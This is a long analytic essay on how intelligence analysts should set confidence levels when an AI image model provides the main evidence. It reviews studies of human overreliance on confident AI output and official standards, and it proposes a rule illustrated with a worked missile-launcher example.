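A cap, like any rule about confidence levels, depends on analysts basing the level on the evidence. But an analyst can see a model's score at a glance, while she has to look up its test record. If she reads "launcher, 0.92" from a model that the agency has tested on only 40 pictures, she may feel that she has strong evidence and write "moderate confidence" where "low" would be right.

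### How to measure the mistake

A researcher could test for this by showing working analysts the same picture of the shed with different scores, then asking for a likelihood and a confidence level separately. A higher score is a good reason for a higher likelihood if high-scoring reports have been right more often. To remove that reason, the researcher could tell the analysts that reports scored 0.72 and 0.92 had the same error rates in the agency's tests. She could also vary the number of tests. The confidence ratings might then look like this:

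| Score | Tests | Careful analyst | Analyst who mistakes the score for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 40 | Low | Low |
| 0.92 | 40 | Low | Moderate |
| 0.72 | 4,000 | Moderate | Low |
| 0.92 | 4,000 | Moderate | Moderate |

The size of the mistake is the average rise in the confidence rating when only the score changes. The same design would work for a language model's wording, with "probably" and "almost certainly" replacing the two scores.

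No public experiment seems to have tested whether working analysts mistake a model's certainty for strong evidence, although the agencies may have run one in secret. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied how reliable the evidence was, but their scenarios contained no model. The closest experiment varied a language model's wording, but its participants were members of the public. The next closest are two experiments in which people, some of them military cadets, got advice on identifying aircraft. Studies of analysts using AI tools have the right participants but are less relevant because they didn't vary how certain the tool seemed.

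### Does assured wording make people believe a model?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed answers from three language models to 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, along with a model's answer to each and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants couldn't see the probability the model assigned internally to its answer.

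In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal scores reached 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information about certainty in those internal scores.

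In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal scores. More assured wording raised people's estimates for all three models. Length also raised them, with the highest estimates for long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and the lowest for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help people spot errors (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements).

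The participants weren't clearly wrong to let the wording influence them. When a person says "I am sure", that is usually informative, and the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen the phrase. The effect of length is more worrying for an analyst, because a language model can write a hundred fluent words on why the dark shape must be a launcher without adding anything to what the picture shows.

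The participants estimated only a probability, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they also thought the evidence was stronger. They also knew little about the topics. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%). An imagery specialist would have more knowledge of her own to check the model's text against.

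Confident wording also persuades people in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The study estimates how often a person would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying reliance rates like this one by how often each model was confident and wrong. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones with the same wording, which is plausible given how badly people told them apart in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. If people relied on both models about equally, they would rely on wrong answers about four times as often with the weaker one.

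### Do people respond to how well tested a model is?

The aircraft experiments are relevant to the other half of the ideal design, the number of tests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

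People changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested, but for AI advice the difference was only about 1.7 percentage points. When the adviser was still being tested, people were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human. They had good reason to take advice, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5.

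Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
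| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested, and whether it was an algorithm or a human made little difference. This is encouraging, since testing is a much better reason for trust than the type of adviser. But the cadets saw no error rate or number of tests, and the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they had said about testing. A vendor's brochure could have the same effect. An analyst who raised her confidence because a model was "extensively tested", without seeing the results, would make much the same mistake as she does with the score.

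The cadets also followed wrong advice less often, perhaps partly because they were better at recognizing the aircraft. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy and knowledge of AI, with cadets having about an 8% chance of following wrong advice and the public about 18%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took part in 2025, whereas the public answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

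The last row of the table probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted algorithms. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so there should have been about 520 easier rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516. According to the paper, these were rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the count suggests that rounds in which the two agreed were also included. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rejection rate could be much lower.

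### People who use AI at work

Studies of people using AI for analysis have mostly tested whether the tools are useful. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian government decision-makers tried a system that drafts situation reports. Their trust grew as they used it, and two of them said their trust depended on how much harm an error could do. Growing trust is sensible if the analysts were checking the drafts and finding them sound, but not if they were simply getting used to the system, because familiarity doesn't make its output more reliable.

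Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool, using the same 50 media articles. This design can show what a tool adds to the work, but not how its apparent certainty affects the people using it. In July 2025, Dreslin and Baweja planned a study closer to this question, in which they would show analysts several model outputs with uncertainty information and interview them about what they saw. Interviews would reveal how analysts talk about a score, though people don't always know what influenced them.

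The most direct workplace evidence comes from town planning. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study of two American planning organizations that used the same AI simulation to forecast how their regions would develop over 20 years. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed the planners at work. At one organization, planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and talked about what "will happen", and people came to treat the forecast as fact. At the other, planners used simpler charts and left out much of the detail, and people continued to treat the forecast as uncertain. The software made speculative scenarios look as polished as reliable ones, so people couldn't judge the quality of the output by its appearance. The study covered only two organizations, so other differences between them could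 explain part of the contrast.

Some people inside American intelligence expect analysts to make the same mistake. A researcher at the National Intelligence University warned in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and readable output make it harder for analysts to hold back when they should. Both are arguments from people who know the work, not measurements. The first fits what Steyvers and colleagues found about wording and length, but nobody seems to have checked whether trained analysts react as the participants in that research did.

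### The officials who were hard to convince

Senior British officials did the opposite in a tabletop exercise in January 2024, scrutinizing AI-derived findings much more than they typically would findings from other sources. Hughes and colleagues gave the 16 officials an invented scenario about election security, with made-up output from a technically plausible classifier. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained and evaluated it, which are good questions to ask when setting a confidence level.

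Others did not feel able to judge. One official "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision" because they knew so little about AI, and so was also rating something other than the evidence. An analyst impressed by a score of 0.92 and an official put off by the word "algorithm" could both misjudge the same test record.

The exercise is weak evidence about how officials behave in ordinary work. Hughes and colleagues warn of the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to act differently when they know they are being watched. Officials who know that researchers are studying trust in AI will probably ask more questions than they would on a busy day at work. Participants with technical expertise led the conversation, and the others were left out of parts of it, so the 16 officials' opinions were not independent. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same findings from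 a human source. The claim that officials were stricter with AI therefore rests on a comparison with how they usually behave, which the exercise did not measure.

More importantly, the officials knew that the findings came from AI. In practice, they might learn only that an analyst had used AI somewhere in the process. Participants in the wider study generally thought that would be enough in most cases. Hughes and colleagues also note that decision-makers are expected to take an analyst's confidence rating at face value. If the analyst writes "moderate" because a score impressed her, a skeptical official has no reason to question the rating.

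### Too much trust and too little

Military history has examples of people trusting automated systems too little and too much. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew rejected this identification and shot the airliner down. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews usually relied on the automated settings.

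The same person can also trust the same model too much in one setting and too little in another. In an earlier example, reports with a score above 0.90 were right 90% of the time in the desert and 40% of the time in woodland. Suppose an analyst gives every such report a 70% chance of being right. She trusts the desert reports too little, by 20 points, and the woodland reports too much, by 30. Because most of the reports come from the desert, 80% are right overall, and she will seem slightly too cautious on average. A study that measured only her average trust would miss that she trusts the woodland reports too much.

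People who distrust AI in general can still mistake a model's score for the strength of the evidence. An official might mark down every AI-derived finding by one level and still rate a finding scored 0.92 above an equally well-supported one scored 0.72. Hughes and colleagues report no such comparison, so their exercise doesn't conflict with the results on wording.

Fact-checkers provide better evidence of distrust, because researchers could compare their decisions with the right answers. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher described an experiment that showed fact-checkers an AI's score for each statement. The fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, and sometimes overrode it when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. Overriding a 95% score is sometimes right, but if the fact-checkers had used the scores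 well, they should have done at least as well as the AI, so they must have given the scores too little weight in at least some cases.

### Does showing the uncertainty help?

An obvious remedy is to show people how sure the model is. This can help only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong, and even then people may not use the information. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labeled items with different kinds of help from a model, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of raters who had no help. The paper gives the differences as changes in log-odds. If we assume that raters without help would get 70% of the items right, the results for items on which the model was wrong are roughly these:

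| Help from the model | Rater's accuracy when the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 70% (assumed) |
| Judgment and confidence | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 52% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 55% |

Wrong advice made the raters less accurate even when they could see the model's confidence. The difference between 52% and 55% is too small to say that adding the confidence helped. The raters did worst when the model also supplied evidence and reasoning, perhaps because a wrong answer is more persuasive with a case behind it. (When the raters saw only the model's judgment, or no judgment at all, the drop was not statistically significant, but in the worst of those conditions it was almost as large as with judgment and confidence.)

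In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants were shown an AI recommendation when predicting people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Some also received explanatory analysis written by a language model, in one of two formats. Neither format significantly changed how accurate participants were, or how often they followed wrong recommendations or rejected correct ones.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) tested how gig drivers responded to different displays of uncertainty in a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected drivers to trust the tool less if it gave a range instead of a single figure, but trust scores didn't differ significantly between the displays. The effects on trust and on reliance were not uniform. An analyst would usually find it harder than a driver to judge what a range is worth, because a driver soon finds out what she actually earned.

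### Can better wording help?

The most promising result comes from matching the model's wording to its internal score, which Steyvers and colleagues simulated with data from their second experiment. They kept only the cases in which the wording already matched the score, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

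Their own answers didn't improve, probably because they had no other knowledge to use once the wording had warned them. An analyst could do more with a warning, for instance by asking a colleague to look at the picture. But the remedy requires access to an internal score that is informative for the material in question. It would also mainly improve the analyst's estimate of likelihood. She can't tell from "I am somewhat sure that this is a launcher" whether anyone has tested the model on 40 pictures or 4,000.

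### Would training or a different order help?

A little training in AI might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, which could move an official from the least knowledgeable group to the moderate one. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared people who already had different backgrounds and didn't train anyone. Among the cadets and the matched public sample, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

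Another common suggestion is to have analysts make their own judgment before they see the model's. An analyst who has written "probably a fuel truck" at least has to notice when the model disagrees. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice, and they usually kept their first answers. But because every participant answered first, the experiments don't show whether the order protected them. To test that, researchers would have to show half of the participants the advice first.

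An analyst could also protect her confidence rating more directly by reading the model's test record and rating the strength of the evidence before seeing the model's score. If she wanted to raise the rating after seeing a score of 0.92, she would have to say what besides the score had changed. This would take little time for one picture of a shed, but it wouldn't help with triage, where the analyst never sees most of the pictures.

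## How should a confidence level be set when a model carries the evidence?

An analyst who rates the evidence before she sees the model's score still has to choose a confidence level of "low", "moderate" or "high". Neither the British nor the American government has published a rule for making that choice when a model supplied the main evidence.

### What the official rules cover

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA, the British office for analytic standards, write guidance on communicating uncertainty that comes from AI. The guidance would include standard terms for a model's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts had used AI. PHIA does not appear to have published such guidance, though it may have issued some in secret. The UK government's guidance on uncertainty and PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) were both published in March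 2025, and neither mentions AI.

Those standards still have some bearing on models. Under them, analysts should record their methods but only "may" mention them in the product. A British analyst should therefore keep a note that a model found the launcher, but she need not tell her reader. She should also say which sources matter most to her key judgments. If the model's report matters most, she would find it hard to leave out.

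American analysts have more rules. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. They must also register their models, audit them and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. Where relevant, they must design AI so that analysts can meet the standards of ICD 203, but that directive doesn't define the confidence levels.

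Most of ICD 505 does not apply to free public AI that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who ran local social media posts through a free public translator might therefore have no duty under the directive to tell anyone they had done so.

Other American rules deal with testing and citation. The federal statute reproduced and summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards. Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 ODNI standardized how agencies cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. A citation helps readers find a source but does not help them judge how much weight it deserves.

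The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's work comes closest to the launcher example. In September 2024, the agency announced a pilot program to accredit AI models for imagery and other geographic intelligence by evaluating how their developers build and test them (NGA, 2024). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has since invited companies to put computer vision models through a 90-day process, after which users would consider them vetted for operational use. Accreditation should make the test results more believable, but the analyst still needs to see them, because a sound test may show that a model has a high false-alarm rate.

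McMahon argued in 2024 for amending ICD 203. The proposed text would require analysts who use generative AI (the kind that produces new text or pictures) to rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, their evidence "and the confidence in those judgments". McMahon left out the large volume of data that agencies process with other kinds of AI, so the amendment would apply to a language model that helped to draft the assessment, but not to the image model that found the launcher. It would also require the analyst to explain her confidence level, but would not provide a method for choosing it.

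McMahon thought ICD 203's duty to describe "methodologies" might already cover a note on the use of AI, but pointed out that an analyst may not know someone used it earlier in the process. The proposal also included an exercise in which one committee writes scenarios of analysts using an AI tool in a crisis, and another works out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

In 2026, a contributor to The Cipher Brief wanted the standards to cover the data given to an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model, and considered ICD 505 only a partial answer. Another contributor that year called the CIA deputy director's four questions about AI "the right starting point" for redesigning the standards. One of those questions is how much confidence machine-generated insights should carry, and neither article answers it.

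### The Turing Institute's scheme

Hughes and colleagues did propose a procedure, which they call "dimensionality reduction". It has four steps:

1. The analyst obtains technical metrics for the model, such as its error rates, and information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. She simplifies these into two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. She combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating for the overall uncertainty of the model's output.
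4. That rating helps her to choose both the likelihood term from the Probability Yardstick and the content of the statement that explains her analytic confidence.

The aim is to spare decision-makers technical detail, for good reason. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled to understand key terms and statistics. They would give more technical readers an annex on request. But they don't define historic consistency, which presumably means how well the model's accuracy has held up over time. They also give no formula for the second and third steps.

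The second step already loses information that the analyst needs. Suppose two models have the same accuracy at sites like the shed, where one in ten has a launcher:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 54% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Accuracy over all sites | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Probability of a launcher after a report | 67% | 86% |
| Probability of a launcher after no report | 1.2% | 4.9% |

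A report of a launcher from model B is much stronger evidence than one from model A, while a report of no launcher is more reassuring from model A. Neither difference can be seen from accuracy alone. A model that never reported a launcher would be right at 90% of these sites. A consistent record isn't enough either, because a model can perform equally well in the same desert for three years and then fail the first time it snows.

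The third step causes a worse problem because it might rate two quite different models "medium". One has a thoroughly measured false-alarm rate of 30%, so its consistency is good but its accuracy is poor. The other had 2 false alarms in 40 tests, so its accuracy is good but it has little history. The first supports a firm estimate of 25%, while the second supports an estimate of 58% that more tests could easily change.

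Using one rating for both statements can also lead the analyst to count a weakness twice. If she sees "low statistical confidence" and changes "likely" to "realistic possibility", she has lowered the probability again for a shortage of tests that the 58% already takes into account. Nothing in Hughes and colleagues' scheme prevents this, although they don't tell her to do it.

The analyst could avoid most of these problems by keeping the error rates, the number of tests and the kinds of site separate until she has written both statements. She could then simplify only what she sends to the decision-maker, and put the full details in the annexes that Hughes and colleagues recommend.

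### What climate science and medicine do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has also struggled to separate likelihood from confidence. In its 2007 assessment, one scale defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so confidence became a second measure of probability. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of science academies, reviewed the panel's work and found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

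In guidance issued the same year, the IPCC gave its authors a confidence scale without probabilities. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". A separate likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The guidance also distinguishes confidence in this sense from "statistical confidence", the term Hughes and colleagues chose.

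Intelligence agencies could usefully copy the practice of rating the inputs separately, because readers can then see why confidence is low. They would need a stricter definition of agreement between sources, which should count only sources that go wrong in different ways, because three leading language models may be worth little more than one independent judge.

Recent IPCC reports often give no likelihood when the evidence is weak, because a likelihood term in them implies high or very high confidence unless otherwise stated. Copying this practice would do harm in an intelligence agency. A climate panel can wait for its next assessment, but a commander with troops near the shed needs to know today how likely a launcher is, even if confidence in the answer is low.

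Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are of a treatment's effect. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Raters then lower it by one or two levels for each serious defect of five named kinds, and can raise it for certain strengths, such as a very large effect. All five defects have a counterpart in the testing of an image model:

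| Defect in GRADE | Counterpart for the launcher model |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Test pictures that the developer had also used for training |
| Inconsistency: unexplained differences between studies | A false-alarm rate that varies from site to site |
| Indirectness: different patients or treatments from those in question | Tests in the desert, when the shed is in woodland |
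| Imprecision: too few patients or events | Only 40 test pictures |
| Publication bias: unfavorable studies that nobody published | A vendor that reports only its good results |

GRADE's list of reasons for lowering a rating applies to AI models better than its method of subtracting levels. Tests of image models have no recognized gold standard like the randomized trial, so it isn't clear where the rating should start. Subtracting the same amount for every defect would also be misleading. A model's failure in woodland can make its report nearly worthless, while a slightly uneven false-alarm rate may hardly matter. GRADE raters use judgment here too, and GRADE's developers don't intend the steps as arithmetic.

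GRADE also separates certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. Doctors can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will probably die without it. An analyst should keep her confidence level separate from the commander's decision for the same reason.

### The launcher, with and without the model

All this can now be applied to the shed. It stands in woodland, and about one in ten comparable sites has had a launcher. The satellite took the picture on 3 October, and the analyst is writing on 7 October. She might have either a well-tested model or a poorly tested one:

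| | Well-tested model | Poorly tested model |
|---|---|---|
| The model: false alarms | 200 in 4,000 launcher-free pictures | 2 in 40 |
| The model: launchers found | 900 of 1,000 | 36 of 40 |
| The input | One blurred picture, coordinates checked | The same |
| Fit to this case | Tests covered many wooded sites, with similar error rates | Nobody recorded the terrain |
| Independent corroboration | None | None |

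The last row still applies even though she also has an intercepted call and three local posts, because they don't make a launcher more likely. A linguist who listens to the call hears only "the long vehicle", which fits a fuel truck equally well, and all three posts go back to one rumor. The imagery doesn't help either, because a specialist has looked at the dark shape and can't tell what it is.

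She can now work out how much the judgment depends on the model by removing its contribution:

| | Probability of a launcher on 3 October | US term |
|---|---|---|
| With the well-tested model's report | 67% | Likely |
| With the poorly tested model's report | 58% | Likely |
| Without any model | 10% | Very unlikely |

The model's report alone moves the judgment from "very unlikely" to "likely", so the judgment depends on the model. To compare the judgment with and without the model, the analyst also has to remove everything else that came from it, such as a summary that repeats its label. If the model's earlier reports helped set the 10%, that figure has to change too. She should not confuse having no model with having a well-tested model that reports nothing, because the lack of a report from such a model would lower the probability to about 1%.

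The same comparison would give a different result if there were strong evidence from another source. Suppose a reliable human source reported seeing the launcher that day, and such a report were 50 times as probable with a launcher there as without one. The probability that the launcher was there would be 85% without any model, and about 99% with either model if the source's and the model's errors were independent. The analyst would then have to scrutinize the human source, and could spend much less time on the model's test record.

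### A proposed rule

No agency has adopted the following rule. It is a proposal, and it combines the removal test with the list of defects.

If removing the model would leave the likelihood term unchanged, the analyst sets her confidence level from the other evidence. If the term would change, she says in the assessment that the judgment depends on a model, and chooses the level as follows:

- Low, if nobody has tested the model on cases like this one, or if a few more tests could easily move the judgment to another likelihood term.
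- Moderate, if the tests are numerous and fit the case, but the judgment has no independent support or depends heavily on a rough prior.
- High, if the tests are numerous and fit the case, and independent evidence points the same way. A model with an extremely low error rate might also qualify without such support, because the prior would then matter little.

Ordinary reasons for doubt, such as a fast-moving situation, can still lower any of these levels. Opacity affects confidence through the fit between the test cases and the analyst's case, so it has no separate level. The less she knows about what the model responds to, the more closely the test cases have to resemble her case. An agency that caps confidence for newly introduced models could also apply that cap to these levels.

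The removal test could also provide the disclosure threshold that Hughes and colleagues wanted. They thought mentioning AI might be needless clutter where its role was peripheral, but recognized that an error in a crucial AI output could invalidate a whole assessment. Asking whether the likelihood term would change without the AI output is a practical way to distinguish peripheral uses from crucial ones.

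For the well-tested model, the analyst might write:

> A mobile missile launcher was likely at the site on 3 October. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which depends on an image model's report from one blurred satellite picture. Without that report, we would have judged a launcher very unlikely. In extensive tests, which included wooded sites, the model wrongly reported a launcher in 5% of the pictures that had none. We have no independent reporting, our estimate of how common launchers are at such sites is rough, and the tests did not include decoys. A clear picture from another satellite pass would raise our confidence.

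For the poorly tested model, the first sentence is the same:

> A mobile missile launcher was likely present at the site on 3 October. We have low confidence in this judgment. It depends on an image model's report from one blurred satellite picture. Without that report, we would have judged a launcher very unlikely. We have tested the model for false alarms on only 40 pictures, and we do not know whether they resemble this site. Further tests could reduce our estimate to a roughly even chance or raise it within the "likely" range. We have no independent reporting.

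Neither statement mentions the model's score of 0.92, because the agency hasn't measured error rates separately for high-scoring reports. Confidence in the first statement is limited to "moderate" mostly for reasons other than the model's opacity. Changing the prior from 10% to 5% or 20% would change the 67% to 49% or 82%, and being able to read every step of the model's calculation wouldn't narrow that range.

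PHIA also wants judgments to include a timeframe. The sentence that began this example, "A mobile missile launcher is likely to be present", has no date, so it is stronger than a picture from 3 October can support. If one launcher in five leaves within four days and no new ones arrive, the 67% falls to 53% by 7 October, which is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale. A commander considering a strike today needs that figure and a warning that the one-in-five estimate is uncertain.

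Both versions also use "likely" for probabilities that could lead to different decisions. If the commander's threshold for a strike were 60%, the 67% for 3 October would have been above it and the 58% would have been below. An annex could give the numbers and the assumptions behind them.

### Objections

One objection is that analysts will write "moderate" whatever the rule is. The middle of three levels is the safest choice for an analyst who expects criticism, and the researchers at the National Intelligence University suspected that analysts already choose it by default. A reviewer could ask the analyst which fact keeps her judgment from "high" and which keeps it from "low". If she can't name either, she probably hasn't rated the evidence. For the well-tested model, the lack of independent evidence keeps the judgment from "high", and the 4,000 tests keep it from "low".

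An agency could also check its confidence ratings against how far its estimates later move. To the extent that confidence means stability, low-confidence estimates should move further, on average, than high-confidence ones when new evidence arrives. If the agency recorded its numerical estimates for a year and found that those at all three levels had moved equally far, the ratings would give readers no information about stability. The agency could run this check without finding out whether there was a launcher in the shed, but analysts would need to have received new evidence about a fair number of their judgments, and the check would have to allow for how much they received.

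Another objection is that a checklist makes guesswork look precise. The worked example may too, since its 67% depends on a partly guessed prior. The contributor to The Cipher Brief who wanted to extend the standards to AI also warned that tradecraft can turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Adding up points for each item would make this worse, because a good score for checked coordinates can't compensate for a model that fails in woodland. The items work better as questions without a total. Even then, two analysts may give the same evidence different confidence levels, and nobody has measured how often this would happen under the proposed rule. An agency could measure it fairly cheaply by giving twenty analysts the same file.

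The work also takes time, and an assessment that arrives after the decision is useless. But the agency can do much of the work in advance by writing up the model's error rates, the number of tests and the kinds of site, perhaps in the model registry that ODNI requires. When a report arrives, the analyst would only have to check the picture, the fit and any other sources.

The most serious objection is that the label "low confidence" can lead people to disregard a useful warning. A busy commander may read it as "ignore this", or an editor may cut the judgment before the commander sees it. George W. Bush declined to attack the Syrian reactor after a low-confidence judgment about the wider weapons program, though he also gave another reason. If analysts learn that low-confidence reports go unread, they have a motive to write "moderate" instead.

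The answer depends on what the report is for. Suppose the commander has troops within range of the shed, and losing them would be five times as bad as moving them. Moving them is then worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that it would prevent an attack. If a launcher would certainly fire on them, the poorly tested model's 58% easily justifies the move, and so does 37%, the cautious end of its error range. The 10% estimate without the model does not. If a launcher would fire only half the time, the 58% becomes 29%, which is still enough, but the 37% becomes about 18%, which is not.

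The same report might be far too weak to justify a strike, so the analyst should send it at once with its low rating. If she waited until she could write "moderate", the troops might still be within range when the launcher fired. She should also say which further check would be most useful. Another satellite pass would take little effort compared with the harm from either mistake.
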